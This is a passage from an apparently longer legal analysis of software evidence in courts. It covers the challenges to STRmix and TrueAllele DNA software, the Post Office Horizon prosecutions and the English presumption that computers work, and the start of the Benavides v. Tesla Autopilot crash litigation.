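In 2021 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, disagreed. Judge Sutton reasoned in *United States v. Gissantaner* that STRmix meets Daubert's first factor, testability, because scientists can count its false positives (people it wrongly links to a mixture) and false negatives (people it wrongly clears). Judge Brann summarized the rest of the reasoning in *United States v. Anderson* (2023). More than fifty peer-reviewed articles had examined STRmix, at least two of them by people with no connection to its developers, and more than 45 laboratories used it. Disputes about whether the testing was adequate generally belonged in cross-examination.

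The error rate came from a study that compared STRmix's results with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to be in the mixture. The program excluded 99.1 per cent of them and gave the other 2,700 or so a ratio that wrongly favoured their being in it. Because that figure includes even the weakest such ratios, it doesn't show how often an innocent person gets a ratio in the millions. It also doesn't show whether the program does worse on harder mixtures, which was the trial judge's concern.

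### Wakefield and the right to confront a witness

New York's highest court reached a similar result in 2022 under the *Frye* test. A jury had convicted John Wakefield of robbing a man and strangling him with a guitar amplifier cord. The state police laboratory could use only four of fifteen loci in the DNA mixture from the back of the victim's shirt collar, and calculated that about one person in 1,088 would fit the mixture. TrueAllele also used faint peaks that the laboratory's rules excluded, and gave a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion for the same sample.

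Wakefield called no expert at the *Frye* hearing. In *People v Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) held that about 25 validation studies, and approval by the state's forensic science commission, showed that the software was generally accepted. She treated whether the code worked "accurately and as intended" as a separate question. Wakefield could have asked the trial judge for the code by showing a particular need for it, but he only sent prosecutors a demand, which they refused.

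He also relied on the Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use a "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence, unless its author testifies. The exception is when the author is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. A laboratory report prepared for a prosecution usually counts as testimonial. Its author is easy to identify when a chemist ran the test and wrote down the result, but harder to identify when a program interpreted the data.

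Wakefield argued that the author was TrueAllele's source code. He said the program used artificial intelligence to draw its own inferences, so its inventor, Mark Perlin, could only repeat its conclusions in court. Perlin's testimony gave this some support, since he said of the calculations that "the computer does the work, we don't".

The court agreed that the report was testimonial, going further than New Jersey's judges had with the Alcotest printout, but it held that the code was not a witness. The right to confront witnesses lets the accused question a person in front of the jury, and nobody can question source code. Cybergenetics had also written the code long before the murder trial, and the code accused nobody. The judges cited *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), which concerned a machine that measured alcohol in blood. Someone had argued there that the machine was the "true accuser",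 but the Supreme Court focused on what the analyst had done. In Wakefield's case, an analyst had chosen settings such as the number of contributors, and both Perlin and the analyst who had processed the DNA samples testified.

Wakefield's better argument was that he needed the code to cross-examine Perlin properly, but the majority held that he had not raised it in time. Three of the seven judges, in an opinion by Judge Jenny Rivera, thought the trial judge should have excluded the TrueAllele results because no independent expert had reviewed the code. They still upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming and included three people who said Wakefield had confessed to them.

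Rivera compared Cybergenetics to a student who writes down the correct formula and an answer but shows no working. She added that in this case no teacher knows the right answer, much as New Jersey's judges had argued in *Pickett*. Her point about versions is stronger, since Perlin said that TrueAllele had gone through 25 version numbers and that his team had made no effort to keep the old ones. Only one of his published validation studies identified the version tested.

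The majority's ruling on confrontation depended partly on Perlin testifying. When a police laboratory runs a licensed program, the witness will normally be an analyst who didn't write it. Perlin himself said the main barrier to adopting his method was teaching analysts enough to testify about it. New York's highest court has been strict about human witnesses. Accurso, in *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction*, describes a robbery case in which the court overturned a conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the DNA witness was involved enough in the final step of the testing. No similar rule requires a witness who knows how the software reached its result. In Hug's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022), Wakefield's lawyer asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the Sixth Amendment requires disclosure of such a program's source code.

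### What Anderson received instead of the code

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identity card. Anderson had a criminal record and was on parole, so the case depended on whether he had possessed the gun. The state laboratory found several people's DNA on the gun but could not say with scientific certainty whether Anderson's was among it. Cybergenetics ran the laboratory's data through TrueAllele, which calculated that the mixture was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to it than if another Caucasian had.

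Brann admitted the result in 2023 after a two-day hearing. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal against that decision, and on 26 March 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, upheld it. Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, described what the prosecution had given or offered the defence:

- the algorithm that TrueAllele follows;
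- the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the profiles from the gun and from Anderson and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory;
- records of tests on the two main parts of the program;
- a log of changes to the source code, including bug fixes;
- the results of five unaffiliated programs that Cybergenetics had run on the same data, all of which gave similar ratios.

The five other programs are the best evidence on the list, because they tested the result in Anderson's own case. Separate teams are unlikely to have made the same programming mistake, but their programs could still share a wrong assumption, such as the number of people in the mixture, which the analyst normally supplies.

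Bove also suggested that the defence could have compared its materials with the source code of the other programs, which was readily accessible. But that comparison would not have shown whether TrueAllele's code carried out its algorithm. On fairness, he wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device" and pointed to prosecutors' other duties to disclose evidence. Those duties cover material that the prosecution team holds, but a private company held this code. Drivers in Minnesota had been in a stronger position, because the state had sought its breath testers on terms that put the code within its control.

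### The error rates

Prosecutors offered 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed; Perlin had helped to write seven of those, and the eighth came from Virginia's Department of Forensic Science. Bove thought Perlin's involvement was a subject for cross-examination, since the reviewers were anonymous and independent. According to Brann, those reviewers did not have access to TrueAllele or its source code. Jeanna Matthews, the computer scientist who had reviewed the code for Ellis, testified that this was unsurprising, because journal reviewers do not try to verify software. That supports her view that peer review cannot replace verification, but it does not make the published test results wrong.

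The false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent came from a 2014 study by Perlin and the Virginia laboratory. It compared each of 100 genotypes that TrueAllele had worked out from evidence with 10,000 random people, a million comparisons in all. At 0.005 per cent, about 50 of them would have wrongly pointed to someone. Perlin put the rate for human analysts at 2 to 6 per cent.

The study's million comparisons are a very large test of whether a random stranger will match. But they reused the same 100 genotypes, so the program had far fewer than a million chances to misread a mixture. The study also can't directly measure very small error rates. If no stranger in a million reaches a given ratio, the usual statistical rule of thumb shows only that the true rate is probably below three in a million.

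Perlin gave a second figure, one in 146 trillion, as the chance that someone who had left no DNA on the gun would score as high as Anderson. TrueAllele calculated this from its own model. Brann held that it was not an error rate for the method, because it concerned a single result and came from the program the defence was questioning. Bove still cited it in his discussion of error rates, without mentioning Brann's objection. The figure also leaves out human and programming errors, as did the company's claim about its ratio in the Virginia case.

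### Six errors in every thousand lines

A defence expert again cited the average of six errors per thousand lines of code, as the declaration for Ellis had. Perlin replied that such an error could hypothetically affect a ratio, but that extensive testing had found no such effect. The court called the defence argument speculation. Anderson's lawyers had the change log, and one of their experts had examined the code for Ellis, but they identified no error in TrueAllele itself.

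The court was largely right on this point, because an industry average, like the error totals for the Alcotest and the Camry, doesn't show that any mistake changes a result. The defence could also have used the working copy and 27,000 profiles to look for wrong results, and Bove mentions no test in which TrueAllele gave one. But the court gave too much weight to the Ellis review when it treated the expert's silence as a further reason to refuse the code. The Ellis experts never got a version of the code that they could build and run, so their failure to report a fault is weak evidence that there was none. Bove did note that Anderson never asked permission to use findings covered by the Ellis protective order.

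### Whose acceptance counts

Anderson's experts, Matthews and the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, said that computer scientists did not accept TrueAllele as reliable. In *Pickett*, New Jersey's judges had thought that computer scientists' acceptance mattered, but the Third Circuit held that the relevant community was forensic DNA identification. It relied on its earlier decisions. On fingerprints, it had looked to forensic identification specialists, and on a simpler DNA method, it had upheld a trial judge who looked to forensic geneticists.

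Bove's main reason was that scientists use software for almost everything, and he could see no clear limit to a rule that required software engineers to approve it. That is a fair worry about a rule that would let one profession veto evidence, but general acceptance is only one Daubert factor, so a judge could hear from software engineers without giving them a veto. Forensic geneticists can judge whether the method makes sense and whether its results look right, but most have no training in checking whether 170,000 lines of code carry out that method.

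The evidence of acceptance also came largely from users. Perlin testified that about 400 organisations and more than 250 criminal defence teams had used TrueAllele, and that it had been ruled admissible in 37 American cases. Its use by defence teams is the most persuasive evidence, since they had no reason to favour the prosecution. The 37 rulings add less, because many courts had relied on one another's decisions.

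### What output tests can miss

The STRmix fault that Queensland's laboratory reported in 2014 shows that tests on known mixtures can easily miss a rare fault. It occurred in about one in 900 of the cases that laboratories later checked, so in a validation study of 100 similar samples there would have been about a 90 per cent chance of the fault not occurring at all. Even if it had occurred, it might not have changed the likelihood ratio enough for anyone to notice.

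Defence experts who read STRmix's code missed its faults too, and separate recalculation caught most of them. A defence expert can do some of that recalculation with the published mathematics and a working copy of the software, but would also need the source code and a way to run it to follow one sample through every step.

### Samples outside the tested range

Anderson had also complained that the state police laboratory had never validated TrueAllele. Brann thought this irrelevant, because Cybergenetics had run the program itself. When a police laboratory runs the software, its own validation does matter, and prosecutors have lost cases on that ground.

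One was in Minnesota, where prosecutors accused Exavier Porter of firing ten shots at a driver in Rochester in October 2022. About two weeks later, cleaners found a pistol in a nearby apartment where the mother of one of his children had lived. The state laboratory concluded that five people had left DNA on it, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio above 100 billion for Porter. He disputed the number of contributors, which an analyst had entered into the software, but not that STRmix worked.

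The laboratory had validated STRmix for mixtures of up to five people. Five people can have at most ten alleles at a locus, and the pistol sample showed ten at one locus. Five people could have produced that result only if all ten of their alleles there were different. Otherwise, a sixth person had contributed or one of the apparent alleles was an artefact of the copying process. In *State of Minnesota vs. Exavier Lloyd Porter*, Judge King found that the laboratory had tested only three different five-person mixtures, none with more than nine alleles at any locus. She also cited a study in which none of the laboratories that examined a six-person mixture counted six people. Of those laboratories, 69 per cent counted four people, 28 per cent counted five and the rest counted three.

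The state answered that a miscount would barely change the ratio for someone who had left much of the DNA. King replied that if there were six contributors, the laboratory's own rules barred it from using STRmix. The state may have been right about the ratio, but its laboratory had no six-person tests to prove it. When a scientist there tried to run some, the program ran out of memory. The analyst who had counted five did not testify, and her notes did not explain how she reached that number. King excluded the pistol result in July 2024.

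She also excluded a simpler result from the gun's magazine, where the laboratory had recovered about 26 cells' worth of DNA. The state wanted to use it to show that Porter had fired the pistol, but DNA can reach an object indirectly, and no evidence tied this pistol to the shooting.

*United States v. Johnston* (2025) involved a different gap in testing. A federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues report in *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* that the judge found the laboratory could not analyse so complex a sample, and that the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed. Nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was on his own comforter, so the judge also held the evidence irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial. The government appealed, and Hausman and colleagues, writing for the Legal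 Aid Society and two associations of defence lawyers, urged the appeal court to uphold the ruling.

Relatives matter because a likelihood ratio usually compares the suspect with an unrelated person. In the earlier example, the suspect has alleles 8 and 10, which make up 10 and 20 per cent of the alleles in the population. An unrelated person has a 4 per cent chance of having the same pair. A full brother inherits the same two alleles a quarter of the time, exactly one of them half the time and neither a quarter of the time. His chance of having the pair is 0.25 + (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.25 × 0.04), or 33.5 per cent. Over ten such loci, the ratio is about 95 trillion if the alternative is a stranger and about 56,000 if it is a brother. The software can do either calculation correctly, but someone has to tell the laboratory that a brother is a realistic alternative.

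Other challenges have failed on the facts. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a man accused of murdering four members of a family challenged the two versions of STRmix that laboratories had used on the evidence. New Jersey had by then replaced *Frye* in criminal cases with a test close to *Daubert*. Judge Lemieux (2025) heard twelve days of testimony and argument. He often cited *United States v. Ortiz*, a 2024 decision in which a federal court in southern California limited the use of such software outside tested conditions. But he found that both laboratories had used STRmix reliably and that none of Caneiro's samples was beyond its capabilities.

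The defence's computer scientists told Lemieux that nobody could call STRmix reliable without a comprehensive review of the software, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. Their argument was weaker than it would have been against a maker that refused all access, because STRmix's developers let defence experts inspect the code. Lemieux still required the state to prove that STRmix was reliable.

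### What the NIST review left open

The trial judge in *United States v. Russell* admitted STRmix evidence without a Daubert hearing. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in a non-precedential opinion that this error was not harmless. The court relied heavily on a 2021 draft review of DNA mixture analysis by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which said that the field lacked "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures containing little DNA.

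NIST dropped that passage from its final review, published in December 2024, and the Third Circuit gave this as one reason not to follow *Russell*. Bove acknowledged that NIST still said there was too little public data for an "external and independent assessment" of these programs. But he answered that courts had never required such an assessment for admissibility, and that peer review and general acceptance were enough.

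That is a reasonable account of the law, but without the underlying data, outsiders cannot work out how a program's error rate changes with the number of contributors, the amount of DNA or the presence of relatives. A single rate for all mixtures does not show these differences. In Porter's case, the Minnesota laboratory's validation study had not measured how often its analysts mistook a six-person mixture for a five-person one, which was the figure that mattered.

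## The Post Office's Horizon system and the presumption that computers work, 1999–2026

Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Without such evidence, prosecutors do not have to satisfy a judge that a computer's records are reliable, as American prosecutors had to do for their software in the breath-test and DNA cases. In the fifteen years after 2000, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches, using records from an accounting system called Horizon that later proved unreliable.

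### Section 69 and its repeal

From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act had put the burden on the party offering computer evidence. The section, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), excluded a document produced by a computer unless that party showed both that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault could not have affected the document.

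In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, made it easy to prove that a computer had been working. Prosecutors used a shop's till rolls to show that a customer had not paid. The court accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working, without requiring a computer expert to testify.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on changing the law, recommended repealing section 69. It thought that the section missed the main source of error, people entering wrong data, and that most computer faults were easy to notice. It also thought the section was becoming harder to comply with, since the person holding a printout often could not vouch for the distant machine that had produced it. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, effective in 2000.

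Courts then fell back on an older rule, which Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, describes as a presumption that mechanical instruments were in order at the time. Judges had applied it to stopwatches, speedometers and traffic lights. The rule suits a stopwatch, because anyone can quickly check it against another, and a broken one is usually wrong every time. An accounting program may handle a million transactions correctly and fail when a clerk presses a key twice, so its usual reliability is weak evidence that a disputed entry is correct. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that computer scientists have never accepted a presumption that all software is reliable.

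A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, and the party relying on the software then has to prove that it was working. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, someone without access to the system is unlikely to have such evidence. In the Post Office cases, Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, kept the fault records, while sub-postmasters (the self-employed people who run most branches) had only a screen, some receipts and a total that didn't add up.

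### How a false shortfall arose

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. Clerks entered each sale, payment and delivery of cash at a terminal, and the program calculated how much cash the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster then counted the cash. If the count was below Horizon's figure, the Post Office demanded the difference. To keep trading into the next accounting period, the sub-postmaster had to make the figures agree, either by paying in the money or by declaring cash that was not there. A false declaration could lead to a charge of false accounting.

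One fault came to light in October 2015 at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland. The branch also ran an outreach service (a part-time counter elsewhere with its own accounts).

1. The branch sent £8,000 in a pouch to the outreach counter. Horizon took £8,000 off the main branch's expected cash.
2. At the outreach counter, the sub-postmaster scanned the pouch's barcode and pressed Enter. Horizon added £8,000 to the expected cash there, which was correct.
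3. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open, so the sub-postmaster pressed Enter again. Each press recorded another delivery of the same pouch.
4. After four recorded deliveries, Horizon's figure for the cash received was £32,000. The counter had received £8,000, so its accounts were £24,000 short.

Anyone who looked only at the outreach accounts would have seen £32,000 arrive and £24,000 disappear. Comparing them with the main branch's accounts would have exposed the mistake at once, because only £8,000 had left. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicated pouches over about five years. Sub-postmasters or the Post Office had corrected 108 of them at the time, and four remained to be explained. The Post Office relied on corrections like these to argue that Horizon was robust. They show that most errors of this kind were caught, but a sub-postmaster whose error was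 missed could not compare the two sets of accounts.

### More than 900 prosecutions

Anyone in England and Wales can start a private prosecution, so the Post Office could bring cases without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. It used its own investigators and lawyers, which meant that the organisation claiming the money also decided whether to charge. It prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015. Other prosecutors brought the rest of the more than 900 cases reported in Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, some in the hope of avoiding a theft charge.

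Seema Misra, who ran the branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, was one of the few defendants whose lawyers challenged the software in detail. She admitted false accounting but denied stealing about £74,000. According to Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, her defence asked several times for more disclosure about the system. The Post Office resisted requests for wider fault records, and the trial went ahead in October 2010 without them. A few days earlier, a Post Office lawyer had received a Fujitsu report about a bug that had caused accounting discrepancies at dozens of branches, but the defence did not get it. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than Misra had used, so it could not explain her losses, but the report would have helped her lawyers question the claim that the system was robust.

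The judge reminded the jury there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken money. He also asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of post offices. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would deter others from joining "the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

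The Post Office also won in civil court. It sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, for about £25,000, and he represented himself. In 2007 the High Court concluded that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 as well as the debt, and went bankrupt.

### The High Court examines the fault records

About 550 claimants, led by a former sub-postmaster named Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held a trial about Horizon itself, without deciding whether it had caused any one claimant's losses. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, later said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million on its defence.

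Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, worked mainly from Fujitsu's support records. Fujitsu's engineers kept a Known Error Log of recognised problems and how to handle them, and opened a ticket for each incident they investigated. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the log, arguing among other things that it belonged to Fujitsu. Minnesota had made a similar argument about the Intoxilyzer's source code. The records were more useful than source code would have been for identifying faults that had actually altered branch accounts.

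Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, gave more weight to Horizon's built-in checks and to statistics. He estimated how often bugs occurred and how many branches there were, and concluded that a bug was very unlikely to account for a given claimant's losses. But the Post Office investigated branches that had shortfalls, not a random sample. Suppose that in one year a bug creates false shortfalls at 30 of 10,000 branches, and people steal from another 30. The chance that the bug affects a given branch is only 0.3 per cent, but it causes half of the 60 shortfalls, so an investigator who assumes theft will be wrong half the time.

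Fraser found Worden's statistics of little help and preferred Coyne's evidence. But the experts agreed there was strong evidence that 12 to 29 separate bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

The court also examined whether Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. This mattered because a prosecutor who attributes every entry to the sub-postmaster has to rule out anyone else who could have made it. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that his team had altered branch data without sub-postmasters' knowledge. Fujitsu's witnesses first disputed his account, then conceded much of it. In the older version of Horizon, Fujitsu staff could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch.

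In his judgment of December 2019, Fraser held that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust and that its successor's robustness was also open to doubt. He found that the version introduced in 2017 was much better, but that with either of the earlier two there was a material risk that Horizon had caused a given shortfall. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat" and referred his concerns about some of the Fujitsu evidence to the Director of Public Prosecutions. The Post Office had settled the claim for £57.75 million a few days earlier, and most of the money went on legal and funding costs.

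### Quashing the convictions

A civil judgment could not overturn a conviction, so the sub-postmasters had to appeal. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that the Horizon data had been essential to those 39 prosecutions, and that the Post Office had failed to investigate the system's reliability or disclose what it knew. The court concluded that the defendants could not have had a fair trial and that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to its conscience. It upheld the other three convictions because they had not depended on Horizon.

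In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of bugs and had not mentioned them in evidence, putting the Post Office in breach of its duty to the court. The Post Office stopped relying on that witness, but the appellants did not see Clarke's advice until late 2020.

Appeals were slow, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. In May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland if they met set conditions on dates, offences and the defendant's work at a Horizon branch. Nobody had to show that Horizon had been wrong in a particular case. Ministers accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people so that everyone else could be cleared quickly. The Act covered cases brought by the Post Office and the public prosecution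 services but not those brought by the benefits department. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), that department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support.

### The presumption or the concealment?

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". On this view, a different presumption would not have stopped a prosecutor willing to mislead the court. The ministry concedes that changing the presumption could help defendants question computer evidence and put more of the work on whoever supplies it.

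The ministry's view has good support. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, is sympathetic to reform but reports no known case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Green suggests that the prosecutions might have gone differently under section 69. But after *Shephard* the section required little more than a witness to say that the computer worked, and Fujitsu employees were willing to say so. One of them used almost the exact wording of section 69 in a statement for the 2019 trial, nineteen years after its repeal.

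Before 1999 some branches used Horizon's predecessor, a program called Capture that ran from floppy disks. Campaigners say that its errors also led to wrongful convictions. Section 69 was in force throughout that time, so if they are right, it didn't protect those defendants. Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

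Critics reply that the presumption made concealment effective. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that sub-postmasters could not rebut the presumption because nobody had told them about the faults. Critics also cite the Court of Appeal's remark in *Hamilton* that defendants were "inevitably unable to discharge that improper burden". But the judges were criticising how the Post Office had run its cases, and did not blame the presumption for that burden.

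The critics have a stronger case on disclosure. A judge who assumes that a computer worked has little reason to order a search of its fault records, and without those records the defendant cannot challenge the assumption. Drivers in Minnesota had faced the same problem over the Intoxilyzer's source code. English prosecutors already had a legal duty to disclose material that might help the defence, but the law set no automatic penalty for withholding it, such as the loss of the computer evidence. Minnesota's trial judges had set such a penalty, and new European rules allow courts to presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence.

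Concealment caused the convictions more directly than the presumption that computers work, but the presumption made concealment easier because the Post Office could win without producing evidence that Horizon was reliable. Neither explanation fully accounts for the people who pleaded guilty. A stricter rule about evidence at trial would have helped them only if their lawyers had known enough to advise them to go to trial.

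### Attempts to change the rule

Several peers tried to use a data bill to end the presumption in both civil and criminal law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. In January 2025 the government issued its call for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence "generated by software", such as accounting records and the output of automated fraud detection. This would exclude evidence "merely captured or recorded by a device", including text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones.

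The ministry drew this line because Section 69, if it returned unchanged, could require proof about every text message in a criminal trial. But the line puts breathalysers on the wrong side, since their software does more than record, as the Alcotest's memory error showed. Mason makes a similar objection about phones, since an extraction report depends on the software that produced it.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, called both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it outdated. It wanted prosecutors and software developers to have to prove that the software was reliable. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, noted that courts presume software works even though its makers routinely disclaim responsibility for its errors.

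A year later the government had still not announced a decision, and peers used the Victims and Courts Bill to press for one. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Chakrabarti proposing on 11 February to bring back section 69. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, suggested there might be another way to resolve the issue, and Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal. Westminster Brief reports that the next day a business minister, Lord Stockwood, told peers his department would work to bring the matter to "its logical conclusion".

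Chakrabarti returned in March with a better-designed amendment. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. A court would have had to be satisfied that evidence was reliable only if it was disputed, so prosecutors would not have had to prove that every phone worked. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, told the House that Levitt had sent him comparisons with other countries. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal courts in both countries continued to function.

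Levitt preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which are written by a committee of judges and lawyers and can be changed without a new Act. Arbuthnot was willing to try this, though he said it would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming that computers are reliable. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called the rule change a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament. Chakrabarti again withdrew her amendment, and the bill became law without it.

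The rule committee discussed the subject on 1 May. Its minutes record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked, an objection that applies to section 69 but not to the March amendment. The committee approved draft changes, concerning two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, for ministers to discuss with the peers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as rules to encourage compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility".

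One of these, section 117, deals with business records. The other, section 129, covers a statement by a machine that depends on information a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. That addresses the Law Commission's old worry about wrong data, but it would do little about a fault like the one at Dalmellington, where the pouch contained £8,000 and the software counted it four times. Section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

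The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee did not include even these modest changes, which it had proposed for Part 20, in its next set of amendments. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June and mostly in force from 5 October, left that part unchanged.

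## Tesla's Autopilot in court, 2019–2026

Horizon and the other programs described so far followed only instructions that programmers had written, but Tesla's Autopilot was partly trained. In the company's 2019 cars, neural networks trained on road video identified lane lines, road edges, vehicles and signs in camera images. Engineers still wrote most of the rules for what the car did with that information, such as how fast it could go on a given road and when it should warn the driver.

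Autopilot's two main functions were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and kept a distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The driver still had to watch the road. Two more systems, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, could alert the driver or brake when a crash was close.

These cars also recorded far more than the 2005 Camry did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), after a crash the car's computer packs its data into a single file, called a snapshot, and sends it wirelessly to Tesla. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index the pieces. Engineers can then make an "augmented video", which shows what the car was detecting and commanding in the moments before the crash.

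### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving the Model S he had bought early that year on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour off the highway, so he pressed the accelerator to reach 62. Autosteer kept steering, but a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

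McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee admitted fault from the start, telling the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about eleven seconds at that speed. He also knew that Autopilot did not stop for signs, but he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

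The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The computer sounded no alarm and did not apply the emergency brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert and logged no reason.

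Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. McGee was not a defendant, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

In May 2023 the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla produced footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had no snapshot. It had searched its index for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024 it repeated that it had nothing more to produce.

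The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and both sides inspected them that October. Tesla extracted more log data but still no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the whole snapshot from the same hardware and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla accepted that it had had the file since the start of the case. The plaintiffs could now make their own augmented video only because the police had kept the computers for more than five years.

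The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a cover-up, saying that someone at the company had tried to delete the snapshot from its servers and that Tesla had persuaded the police investigator not to ask for it. They wanted Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proved.

In April 2025 Bloom refused both requests. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, and she attributed the delay to negligence. The plaintiffs also had all the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert costs that its failure had caused.

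Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the trial judge in *Benavides* had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the crash data. This seems to confuse *Benavides* with another fatal crash case, in which a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla that month for failing to produce documents about vehicle testing (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*).

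The jury heard about the missing snapshot anyway. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about it. Bloom eventually ruled that the episode could not support punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects.

Tesla had a fair objection, since how the company later searched its servers does not determine whether a car was badly designed in 2019. The plaintiffs could reply that a company might hide data because it knows the data are damaging, and that Bloom had found only that their evidence fell short of the very high standard for a default judgment. The jurors were free to reach their own view, but they gave no reasons, so nobody knows how much the episode influenced them. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' two main experts, told a reporter afterwards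 that she thought the episode explained the punitive damages.

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

The car had worked as Tesla designed it to, so the plaintiffs did not need the malfunction doctrine, which had helped people suing Toyota when nobody could identify the fault. The Tesla plaintiffs had to show that the design was defective and that it was a cause of the crash, though not necessarily the only one.

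Florida plaintiffs can prove a design defect under either of the usual tests, by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect or that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A state statute requires the jury to consider the state of technical knowledge when the product was made, not when it caused the injury.

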